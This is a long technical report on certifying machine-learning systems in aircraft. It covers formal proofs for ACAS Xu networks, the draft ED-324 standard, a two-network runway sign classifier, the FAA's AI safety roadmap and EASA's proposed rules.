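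The proofs began with DeepPoly, a fast tool based on abstract interpretation, which dealt with the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, then worked on the rest for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. For networks of the kind that Katz and colleagues had checked, the failed boxes took up 974 kB, which is about 40,600 boxes at 24 bytes each. For two designs that Damour and colleagues trained themselves, they took up only about 4 kB, or about 170 boxes.

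These results cover only the case where both aircraft fly at fixed speeds with no vertical separation. The researchers chose speeds they considered the worst case most of the time. This left 304,000 boxes, and letting the speeds vary would give about 36.8 million, 121 times as many. If those boxes were as difficult as the original ones, the slower stage would take eight to ten months with the same tools and computers. It should take much less time with the solvers available in 2026.

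### What the proofs replace

Where a box passes, the proof replaces much of the argument about data and training. The applicant does not have to show that the data are representative. Damour and colleagues trained and evaluated their networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, which developers normally use separate test data to detect. A generalisation bound is also unnecessary. Even a small one, like those the MLEAP consortium obtained for its ACAS Xu networks, allows some wrong advisories without showing where they are. The proof concerns only the finished network, so it holds even if nobody knows who trained the network or how.

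### What the proofs leave open

If a table recommends the wrong turn, a network that matches it will recommend the wrong turn too. The tables depend on a model of how aircraft behave, and in the simulations they do not prevent every near collision. Showing that the tables are good enough is a separate task from showing that the network matches them.

Matching the table's best advisory in each situation may also be insufficient. ACAS Xu allows for sensor errors by adding up weighted scores across several possible situations and choosing the advisory with the lowest total. Suppose two situations are equally likely. The table gives clear of conflict 9 and a turn 10 in the first, and 5 and 0 in the second. The totals are 14 and 10, so the turn wins. If a network gives clear of conflict 1 instead of 9 in the first situation and otherwise matches the table, it still has the same best advisory as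 the table in each situation. But its totals are 6 and 10, so clear of conflict wins. Julian and colleagues' training method encouraged networks to exaggerate the lead of the best advisory in this way. Damour and colleagues also developed simulations that compare the two systems over whole encounters, which could reveal such differences.

Rounding creates another gap. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but an airborne computer rounds its results. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is selected. An applicant could require the best score to differ from the next best by more than the largest possible rounding error, but more boxes would then fail and need the tables.

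Solvers make rounding errors too, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these errors kept Reluplex from guaranteeing its results. They reported 35 counterexamples to property 2, but the 2026 results allow at most 34 in the same 36 networks, so one of theirs was probably false.

The applicant must therefore qualify the solver or check its output independently. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its clean record is limited evidence of reliability, because the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They eventually want solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. An applicant could then qualify a small checker instead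 of a large solver.

The rest of the system, including the sensors, the checking module and the code that runs the networks, still needs conventional assurance. Damour and colleagues' argument for the complete system has 120 elements, and the proofs about the networks support only some of them.

### Why a camera has no such table

There are too many possible images, even small ones, to list in a table. A bigger computer would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to supply the correct answer for each image. The ACAS Xu developers could calculate the answers in their table from a model of the encounter between aircraft, but nobody has a comparable model for finding a runway in an image.

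Solvers can still prove local properties of vision networks, meaning properties that concern slight variations of a single image. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a much smaller version of YOLO, the family of object detectors that the MLEAP consortium used to find dents. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still detect the object after any small enough change to the pixels.

In a second benchmark, researchers put an image generator in front of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator draws each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene, so the combined network has only four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. However, the proofs apply only to images that the generator can draw. To rely on them, an applicant would have to show that those images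 cover what a real camera would see, which is again the question of completeness that EASA raises in DM-07.

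## The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard, and the argument for using existing rules

For a network that reads camera images, an applicant still needs evidence about data and training. EASA's concept paper states what that evidence should show but leaves most of the methods open. In conventional avionics, an industry standard supplies the methods, and a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one for machine learning since 2019. The draft is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A group led from the Technical University of Munich has argued that developers can already certify less critical networks under existing standards.

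### Why regulators rely on industry standards

Manufacturers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic and want to prove its safety only once. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that regulators traditionally recognise each other's approvals based on jointly written standards, which each regulator builds into its own rules. DO-178C is the classic example.

According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation has nearly 500 members and draws on about 5,000 experts in some 50 working groups. It develops just over half of its standards with RTCA and about a sixth with SAE. Regulators sit on many of the committees, so they can object to a draft long before anyone asks them to accept the finished standard. The drawbacks are that the companies that will have to comply do much of the writing, and that consensus takes years.

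### Seven years of drafting

The machine-learning committee, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, has members from companies, authorities and universities. Its two chairs come from Airbus and Thales. After its 2021 Statement of Concerns, the committee published a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which is also EUROCAE's ER-027. The taxonomy gives developers and regulators common names for the techniques, but it contains no objectives or safety guidance.

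The standard itself has taken much longer. According to SAE Update (2024), about 40 members met in Brazil in December 2023 to work on draft 5B, and more than 100 others joined online. In August 2025, the committee described draft 7 to the FAA in its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By then, an SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from August 1 to mid-September, and non-members could take part if they registered.

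In August 2025, the committee planned to hold a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publish the standard in June 2026, but it missed the June date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of December 31, 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the same date, as checked on October 2. As of early December 2026, ED-324 is still a draft. EUROCAE expects to publish supporting information, worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning in June 2027, so the first users will wait about six months for examples even if the committee meets its new date.

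### What the draft covers

Slides from the committee and papers by engineers who have tried the draft describe its main features, though the committee may still change the text. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground-based air traffic systems. It covers only models that developers train with supervised learning and freeze before service. Applicants must still assess how severe a failure could be, and they cannot use the standard for anything above Level C or the equivalent levels for ground systems.

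The committee's machine-learning constituent is much like EASA's. It can contain several items of software and hardware, or it can be a small part of one item, such as a single network inside a larger program. Its boundary marks where conventional development stops and the new process begins.

That process follows the first V of the W-shaped process, from requirements and data to training and verification. It also has a separate validation step, in which developers check that the constituent's requirements and architecture are correct and complete.

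Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this as a new layer between existing standards, which remain unchanged. ARP4754B, which governs the development of whole aircraft systems, is above it, and DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware are below it. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), a video series by committee members, also covers the draft's use of formal methods and its link to ARP4761A, the safety assessment standard.

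As in DO-178C, the effect of a failure on safety determines which objectives apply and which records the applicant must produce. The number of objectives was still changing in August 2025.

### Carrying a trained model onto the aircraft

The draft also introduces a document called the machine-learning model description. It records every operation in the trained network, how the operations connect and the final weights, but leaves out anything needed only for training. Software engineers then implement the description much as they would an ordinary specification.

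*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) works out how closely the airborne version of a model has to match the trained model. Suppose the trained model has an average error of 2.8% on the test set, and the requirement allows 3%. If the airborne version's output differs from the trained model's by at most ε on every test input, its average error can be at most 2.8% + ε. Engineers can therefore allow differences of up to 0.2 percentage points without measuring the average error again.

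Even a small difference can be hard to rule out, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Valot and colleagues therefore define four levels of detail for the description. The simplest gives only the mathematics. The next three add, in turn, the number format, the order of operations, and the way the hardware carries them out. At the last level, the two versions should give identical outputs.

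Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA later applied the draft to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no sensor for this, so crews add up pessimistic estimates for the airframe, fuel, passengers and cargo. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) assumes Level C. The network's input is 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, each recorded 25 times at half-second intervals.

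Nobody can specify the correct weight for every combination of measurements, so the requirements are mostly statistical or numerical:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Performance | Average error below 3% of maximum take-off weight, and at least 80% of the variation in weight explained |
| Generalisation | At least 99% probability that performance across the ODD is within 5% of the measured value |
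| Stability | The smallest possible change in every input moves the output by less than a thousandth of its range |
| Robustness | No calculation exceeds its permitted range for any permitted input |
| Replication | The airborne network gives exactly the same output as the trained one |
| Speed | One estimate in less than a millisecond |

Some of the network's original functions could produce values without limit. To meet the robustness requirement, the engineers replaced them with functions that cut off values outside a fixed range.

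The generalisation requirement is much easier to meet than the bounds that defeated the MLEAP consortium, because it concerns an average measured on separate test data. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 1,500 independent take-offs would be enough to confirm the average error:

n ≈ (2.58 × 0.76 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,500

Here 2.58 corresponds to 99% confidence, 0.76 is the spread of the errors' sizes relative to their average, and 0.05 is the permitted 5%.

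But an average can hide rare, large errors. Suppose the network is wrong by 40% of maximum weight on one take-off in a hundred, and by 2% on the rest. The average error is then 2.4%, which passes. The network would also pass the explained-variation test if the helicopters' weights had a standard deviation of more than 10% of the maximum. If an error of 40% counted as a major failure, one in a hundred would be far too many. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at set thresholds, which makes the choice of thresholds critical. For this system, the safety assessors would probably also want a limit on large errors.

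### How the draft compares with EASA's concept paper

The two documents share the W-shaped process, the machine-learning constituent and the idea of learning assurance. The main differences are in scope.

| | EASA's Issue 02 | Draft ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Learning assurance, explainability, human factors, ethics and risk mitigation | Mainly learning assurance, with separate reports on human factors and information security |
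| Type of learning | Supervised, and unsupervised at Level D | Supervised |
| Highest level accepted at first | C | C |
| Scaling of objectives | By assurance level and by the system's authority | By effect on safety |
| Checks after conversion | Repeat the main tests on the converted model | Show that the converted model matches the model description |

The weight estimator has a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, the kind of protection EASA wants. But the monitor uses unsupervised learning, which is outside ED-324's narrower scope, so an applicant would need another way to get it approved.

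The last row of the table could save developers a lot of work. Valot and colleagues argue that if the airborne model preserves the trained model's behaviour, developers do not have to repeat all the earlier verification. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers can check this only after integrating the model into the wider system or software, because the model may be split across several items.

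The boundary with DO-178C is also unsettled. Valot and colleagues found it unclear how the constituent's requirements relate to DO-178C's high-level requirements, so they treated the two as the same. They also stored the network's weights as a parameter data item, a file that changes how a program behaves without changing the program itself. This allows Airbus to retrain the network without redoing the records for the code. The Munich group had rejected this option because DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which the group considered impossible for a large network.

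### The case for existing standards at Level D

The Munich group's argument depends on where a trained network fits among DO-178C's documents. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) note that a trained network is a long list of multiplications and additions, so programmers can code directly from it. They therefore propose training the network during system development, before the software process starts, and then giving it to the software team as low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, already allows something similar for models designed by hand.

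The high-level requirements are still written as ordinary text, for example that the system must recognise a certain sign at a certain distance. At Level D, developers must test the program against these requirements. DO-178C has no Level D objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so developers do not have to trace individual weights or measure which parts of the code the tests reached. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet every Level D objective for a supervised network that does not change in service.

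This is a convincing reading of DO-178C, but meeting the same objective may provide less confidence in a network than in hand-written code. Testers of the autopilot's flare rule knew that its behaviour changed at 50 feet, so they could try heights just above and just below that. Testers of a network do not know which small change in an image will change its answer, so they can infer less about similar inputs from a successful test.

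Moving training out of the software process also moves it from DO-178C to the system standard, whose objectives Dmitriev and colleagues themselves describe as black-box goals. A developer could meet all of them without showing that the training data were complete. This is close to black-box acceptance, which may be reasonable for a function whose failure only slightly increases a pilot's workload.

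### A runway sign classifier at Level C

The Munich group then tried to extend the approach to Level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds and reads airport signs through a camera on a taxiing aircraft. A version that only shows the signs to pilots would be Level D. The study covers a more critical version, which could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. The group left for later a version for fully autonomous taxiing, which would be Level A or B.

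At Level C, developers have to meet objectives for low-level requirements and coverage, so the method that worked at Level D is not enough. The group added redundancy by having two networks examine each image and a conventional program, called the safety monitor, compare their outputs.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes likely locations |
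| Main image-processing network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same sign and the area their boxes share is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size would pass if they overlapped by about half. The group chose this low threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

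Under the system standard, this arrangement lets each network drop to Level D while the whole system stays at Level C. The group then went through 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. It left out those for source code and for supporting work such as planning, which it considered much the same for any software.

| How the group met the objectives | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
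| Directly | 14 | Peer review of written requirements, and tests of the networks |
| By testing the trained network instead of the compiled program | 4 | Showing that the program matches its low-level requirements |
| By relying on the two-network design | 5 | Tracing low-level requirements, and structural coverage |

In the last row, the group's detailed analysis gives redundancy as the reason for only four of the five objectives. The fifth concerns how parts of the software exchange data and control each other. The group says conventional analysis could satisfy this objective. It did not carry out that analysis or test a version on airborne hardware.

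The study goes beyond DO-178C in how it handles data. The group wrote requirements for the images, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. A software tool linked every image to the requirements it met. This process is much closer to EASA's data management than to conventional software development, so the study does not really show that the existing standards are enough at Level C.

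The records also show that much work remains. The conditions can combine in 1,296 ways, but the published count covers only 552 images, so at least 57% of the combinations have no image. Only 48 images show snow. The counts for the four kinds of weather total 480, leaving 72 images without a weather label. Reviewers could easily find such gaps from the tool's output, which is a good argument for this kind of tracing.

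The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images. But even no errors on 552 independent images would only support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.8%. All the images came from simulators, so the study did not measure performance on a real airfield.

### Whether a second network can replace missing evidence

Redundancy can compensate for missing evidence about each network only if the networks rarely make the same mistake. If two networks each misread 1% of signs and their errors are independent, both will misread about one sign in 10,000. If a tenth of the signs misread by one network are also misread by the other, both will misread one in 1,000.

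The Knight and Leveson experiment is a reason to doubt that the errors will be independent. The Munich group also trained the two networks on different images, which should help, but both simulators may leave out the same things, such as dirt on a sign or glare on a wet surface. The group measured how closely the two networks' boxes matched but did not report how often both networks were wrong together. Without that figure, the main argument for the five remaining objectives rests on the differences in design.

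Regulators would probably not accept the drop to Level D for now, since EASA bars such reductions inside a machine-learning constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA did not relax its requirements for Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude network even though it was only one component of a larger system.

The monitor creates another problem because it blocks the output when the networks disagree. For a system that should stop an aircraft at a holding position, a missing answer may be almost as bad as a wrong one. The safety assessment would have to consider what happens when the system gives no answer, which could be in up to 5% of cases.

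### What a new standard adds, and what the wait costs

Dmitriev and colleagues wanted machine learning to be usable at once, without new regulations. In 2022, they warned that consensus standards can take many years, and the timetable for ED-324 has proved them right. The delay is harder to justify because the first issue will cover only Levels C and D, for which they had already proposed a method. Committee members have not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B.

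Applicants can proceed without the standard, but they have to negotiate the evidence for each project. Collins and the FAA did this for the cruise-altitude network at Level D. Collins described the network's operational design domain, training data, training process and test results. The FAA worked within its existing approval process but considered evidence that DO-178C does not require.

A new standard would have the advantage of giving everyone the same starting point. The Munich group chose to write data requirements, use two simulators and check the links between images and requirements. Another company could claim compliance with the same DO-178C objectives without doing any of this. A common standard would make such omissions harder to defend, though applicants and regulators would still have to judge how much data is enough.

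The two approaches are less opposed than they seem. Dmitriev also helped write a 2022 description of the committee's development cycle with Fateh Kaakai, one of the committee's chairs. In its comparison with EASA's guidance, the group found possible gaps in the newer approach too, such as the lack of an EASA objective corresponding to DO-178C's requirement to check that test procedures are correct. Existing rules seem adequate for simple advisory functions at Level D if the regulator also asks about the data. At Level C, the sign classifier is a stronger argument for new objectives than against them.

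Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to finish the joint standard, ED-324, and recognise it on both sides of the Atlantic, as they did with DO-178C. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects ED-324 to become a means of compliance with EASA's future rules. Until then, Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects, clearer interim guidance and greater use of the existing agreement under which the United States and the European Union accept each other's findings. They fear that companies may otherwise have to certify the same network twice, which would make many projects too expensive.

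EASA and the FAA may not recognize the standard, however. EASA wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, to address the whole development process, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. It also worries that the standard will arrive too late to support EASA's own rulemaking. The FAA objects more fundamentally that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model that will fly.

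## The FAA roadmap and its principles for learned systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a 31-page plan for approving AI in aircraft. An advisory committee had asked for one in 2022 because companies had no agreed method for showing that such systems are safe. Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, led the work. The Air Current reported that the FAA quietly released the roadmap at a meeting of specialists on July 24, 2024, while Pham's *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024) dates the official release to August.

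The roadmap imposes no requirements and is not a means of compliance. Applicants still have to satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA expects those regulations to be adequate for trained models but considers its guidance on software and electronic hardware inadequate for them, so most of the planned work concerns new methods. Seven principles guide this work.

| Principle | Practical consequence |
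|---|---|
| Work within the aviation ecosystem | Applicants use existing rules and safety assessments except where these prove inadequate |
| Focus on safety | The FAA considers bias only where it affects safety, for example if a pilot-health monitor works less well for some ethnic groups |
| Avoid personification | People and companies remain accountable for what a system does |
| Differentiate between learned and learning AI | Models that change in service need separate methods, which will come later |
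| Take an incremental approach | The FAA agrees on evidence project by project before it writes general policy |
| Leverage the safety continuum | Developers begin with low-risk functions and aircraft |
| Leverage industry consensus standards | The FAA helps to write standards such as the draft ED-324 and uses them where it finds them suitable |

### Learned and learning AI

Learned AI is a model that developers train and then freeze before it enters service. Learning AI continues to change in service.

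Suppose a manufacturer retrains its runway finder every year on images collected from aircraft in service. Each new version is still learned AI, and the manufacturer has to show that it is safe before installing it. If each aircraft instead adjusted its own network after every landing, it would no longer be running the version the FAA approved after its first flight, and two aircraft of the same type would soon have different networks.

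Nobody could assess every version of a system that keeps learning, so the applicant would have to show that the learning itself is safe. The FAA warns that a system might learn something false and get worse, and that new regulations may be necessary, perhaps with recurrent certification. Interviewed by Adams in *I'm Here to Learn*, Pham compared the problem to adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings in flight. Regulators examine the rule that governs the adjustments, because some adaptive controllers fluctuate too much to be usable. Pham said the FAA was studying learning AI in the same way but had reached no clear conclusion. The roadmap gives learning AI low priority and expects it to remain in early research for more than three years.

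Frequent retraining on the ground is also difficult because each update needs its own evidence. The FAA wants methods that keep this work proportionate. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air taxi company, hopes manufacturers will be able to update models periodically without full recertification. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Durand called safe updating the next big question.

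### What evidence the FAA wants for a learned system

The applicant starts with the usual safety assessment, which gives the model an assurance level. The FAA divides the remaining work into two steps. Engineers first treat the trained model as a mathematical function and show that it does what the aircraft needs. They then implement that function in software and hardware using conventional methods.

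The first step is the hard one because nobody can trace a network's weights to higher-level requirements. The FAA also expects difficulty with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out the consequences, because some of a network's failures may be impossible to identify in advance.

The roadmap suggests formal methods, new testing tools and a new framework for traceability. It also suggests extensive stress tests of the model, followed by tests of the system and the whole aircraft. It does not specify how much of each would be enough.

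The FAA has since been more specific in meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to write requirements and provide evidence. The table applies them to the runway finder.

| Characteristic | What the applicant would show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the network's output matches the labels in the data |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside its ODD, and what it does outside |
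| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be on new images |
| Level of confidence | How good its output is, as a statistical measure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the image changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all the valid inputs |

An assessor with suitable test data could measure the first five on the finished network without seeing any training records. Data completeness requires an account of what the data contain and what they leave out. Pham told Adams that "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement", so the FAA faces the same unsolved problem as EASA with DM-07.

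### Starting with low-risk uses

The amount of evidence an applicant needs depends on the function and the aircraft. The FAA calls the range of acceptable risk the safety continuum, with scheduled passenger flights at the strict end and small drones and experimental aircraft at the other. A system whose failure could cause loss of control would normally be Level A on an airliner, but the FAA suggests that Level D may be appropriate on a small drone. The FAA also suggests starting with new functions whose failure has only minor effects.

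Collins Aerospace tested this approach with its cruise-altitude network. Evans reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel the network added no new capability. Collins built it to test the route to certification and worked with the FAA for more than a year. This work produced an approved issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle a new certification question. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agreed method applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

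The roadmap also proposes that industry write a standard for black-box validation of learned systems where that approach is adequate. For a minor failure condition, the formula that Butler and Finelli used gives about 4,600 hours of testing without a failure at 99% confidence, or a little over six months on one test rig. Black-box acceptance is therefore conceivable at Level D if the tests resemble real operation.

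### Who is responsible

The FAA holds designers and developers responsible for an AI system's performance, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. It reasons that when automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for the task moves to the system's designer. The designer must therefore state which tasks the system performs and which remain with people.

Describing the system as a colleague would blur that division. It could also mislead pilots about how the system fails, because a network can go wrong in ways no person would. The roadmap accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions but rejects the idea of an AI co-pilot. EASA's concept paper is less strict about such language and describes a virtual co-pilot called Proxima.

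The same rule covers AI that companies use during development. The FAA notes that AI can label training data, generate other AI models and draft certification documents, and that its output may be false. Companies remain responsible for their products and their evidence "regardless of how those artifacts are created". If a language model produces a false link between a requirement and a test, the company is as responsible for it as if an engineer had written it.

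The FAA also suggests that language models could eventually carry out software testing and requirements tracing more reliably than people do, and it gives high priority to research on this. The roadmap does not explain how a company should check the models' work.

### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA have been exploring another route to approval, for software that does not suit the existing standards. Instead of working through a list of objectives, the applicant argues that the product has three Overarching Properties:

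- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what people want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the autopilot's flare rule, Intent concerns whether 50 feet is the right height to start the flare, Correctness whether the program starts it there, and Innocuity whether any other code in the program could do harm. The applicant supports each property with premises and each premise with evidence, but does not have to follow a particular development process.

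GE engineers tried this on a trained model in the FAA-sponsored July 2026 study of a runway alignment system. The study does not represent FAA policy. The system is hypothetical and would use cameras on the nose and both wings to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Each camera's images pass through a filter, which rejects unfamiliar ones, to a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates to steer. GE assumed Level A because missing guidance could be as catastrophic as wrong guidance. The filter therefore cannot fully protect the aircraft, since rejecting every image would leave it without guidance.

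To show Intent, the applicant argues that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the training data suit the expected conditions, and that the network will not receive inputs outside its training. To show Correctness, the applicant provides evidence about the training process and tests the network on separate qualification data.

Innocuity is the most difficult, because nobody can find and remove the part of a network that has learned something unwanted. GE instead asks safety assessors to identify every way the network could contribute to an unsafe outcome, then write a requirement for each one. Some of these requirements apply to other equipment. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if the three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

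As with the Munich group's two networks, this protection fails if all the networks make the same mistake. GE also concedes that it is hard to prove the assessors have found every possible failure.

### Where the arguments could need less process evidence

EASA expects evidence from each stage of the W-shaped process. GE examines the network twice, once after training and optimisation and once on the aircraft's hardware or a suitable substitute. It doesn't prescribe how to support a premise, so an applicant might do without the generalisation bound, the training curves or the repeated training in EASA's objectives if other evidence were strong enough.

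GE also requires the developers to have no access to the qualification data. A company with poor records could meet this condition by freezing the model before collecting the qualification data. It would still need evidence about the training data and the training process, so GE's version requires more than black-box acceptance would.

### Why reviewers might disagree

The same freedom makes the arguments hard to judge consistently. GE keeps its premises general so they fit many systems, and leaves engineers to plan how to support them at each assurance level. Applicants could offer very different evidence for the same premise, and reviewers could disagree about whether it was enough.

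GE's examples show how this might happen. One requirement is that the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line, but it sets no limit on the error. The network GE studied had an error score of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images. A reviewer who accepted the requirement as written would have no grounds to object to the night result. A stricter reviewer would call the requirement incomplete and conclude that the system lacked Intent.

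The training data must also cover all "known" variations in the input that could affect the output. A team that has studied the problem carefully will know of more variations than a careless team, so it will find the requirement harder to meet.

GE presents these as examples, and a real project would need more detailed requirements. EASA's objectives also leave much to judgement, but they form a fixed list, which makes omissions easier to spot. A reviewer can easily see that an applicant has supplied no generalisation bound, but needs more skill to notice that an argument lacks a premise. Published examples of accepted arguments would help.

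### What followed the roadmap

The FAA planned to draft a policy statement by the end of 2024. The statement would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents, and to start discussing a route to certification early. A memo would list points for those discussions, and position papers would follow in early 2026 to turn lessons from several projects into stable policy.

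The FAA does not appear to have published any of these, or a second version of the roadmap. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. The page shows only current consultations, so an earlier draft may have been posted and removed. The Collins issue paper remains the clearest practical result of the project-by-project approach.

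The technical exchange meetings have continued. In March 2024, Neogi (2024) asked in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* what evidence is enough to show that an AI component meets its requirements. At the August 2025 meeting, FAA officials previewed an Automation Framework. Head (2025) reports in *FAA to clarify its automation approach in forthcoming framework document* that the framework defines terms and categories for approving highly automated aircraft, whether or not they use AI.

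The FAA is also considering AI for its own work. The roadmap raised the possibility that a language model could one day read all of an aircraft's documents and look for gaps. In November 2026, the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, named certification projects as a possible use of AI (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*).

The FAA's cooperation with EASA has produced commitments but no shared method for learned systems. Pham's 2024 slides credited EASA's earlier work with helping to shape the roadmap and listed mutual acceptance of design approvals as a goal. In June 2026, the two agencies agreed to harmonise their approval processes for advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies' leaders will review progress regularly.

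### How the FAA and EASA differ

| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | 31-page roadmap with seven principles | 283-page concept paper, with 48 objectives for learning assurance alone |
| Binding force | None; issue papers settle individual projects | None, although EASA has proposed rules; review items settle individual projects |
| Order of work | Projects first, general policy later | General objectives first, then projects |
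| Initial limit | Low-risk functions first, with no fixed ceiling | Level C for supervised learning |
| Ethics | Only where it affects safety | A required part of the assessment |
| Black-box evidence | Possibly adequate for some systems | Not adequate as a general approach |

EASA's longer document makes planning clearly easier for applicants. A company can read the objectives before it collects its first image and design its records to match. Under the FAA's approach, the company has to agree on the evidence during its own project, and others learn little unless the FAA publishes the result. In the roadmap, the FAA planned to spread those lessons through the position papers, so the papers' apparent absence is a serious weakness.

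The FAA's approach has the advantage of letting applicants propose better evidence without first explaining why they have not met a published objective. This flexibility is useful because nobody yet knows which evidence best predicts how a network will perform in service. EASA's list, for example, includes a generalisation bound that the MLEAP consortium could not make useful for large networks.

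The FAA also seems more willing to give weight to measurements of the finished model, which could help a company whose model performs well but whose development records are poor. But in its one agreed example, Collins's evidence still covered the training as well as the test results, even at Level D.

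## EASA's proposed rules of 2025 and draft concept paper of 2026

EASA's learning assurance objectives began as advice, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the main reason EASA is now turning them into rules. The 2024 Act regulates AI across the economy, and its strictest technical requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, apply to high-risk systems. Article 10, for example, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. This requirement is close to EASA's objective DM-07.

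These requirements reach aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the law that gives EASA its powers, so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the requirements into account. EASA must then work out what the requirements mean for aircraft. According to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), the record of a November 2025 meeting with national authorities, EASA wants aviation-specific rules so that companies do not have to comply with the broader Act.

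### From a binding regulation to detailed specifications

EASA is doing this work under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, start from Issue 02 of the concept paper. EASA would first propose a general framework, with general means of compliance and guidance. It would then adapt the rules for the fields that Article 108 covers (airworthiness, drones and air traffic services), and later the rules for other fields, such as aerodromes. The terms list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intended to amend.

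EASA first planned a set of AI requirements called Part-AI. By November 2025, it had cancelled that plan in favour of detailed specifications, which it described to the national authorities as soft law. It argued that these would be more flexible and make better use of aviation's existing approval processes. EASA also expected to make most of the later changes for individual fields through guidance. The result may therefore resemble DO-178C, which is optional, though companies rarely avoid it in practice.

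EASA published the framework on November 10, 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists three layers: detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. For the runway finder, a specification might require a set of images that represents the whole ODD. The means of compliance might be to divide the ODD into cells and count the images in each, and the guidance might explain how to choose the cells. A company with a better method could propose it without asking EASA to change the specification.

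### What the proposal keeps from the concept paper

Like Issue 02, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA called it the first step of the rulemaking task in an announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In *Navigating the Runway*, published by the trade publisher Halldale, EASA described the main requirements, most of which closely resemble objectives in the concept paper.

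| What a company would have to do | Closest objectives in Issue 02 |
|---|---|
| Define the operational domain of each system | DA-03 |
| Use data that accurately represent operating conditions | DM-07, DM-08 |
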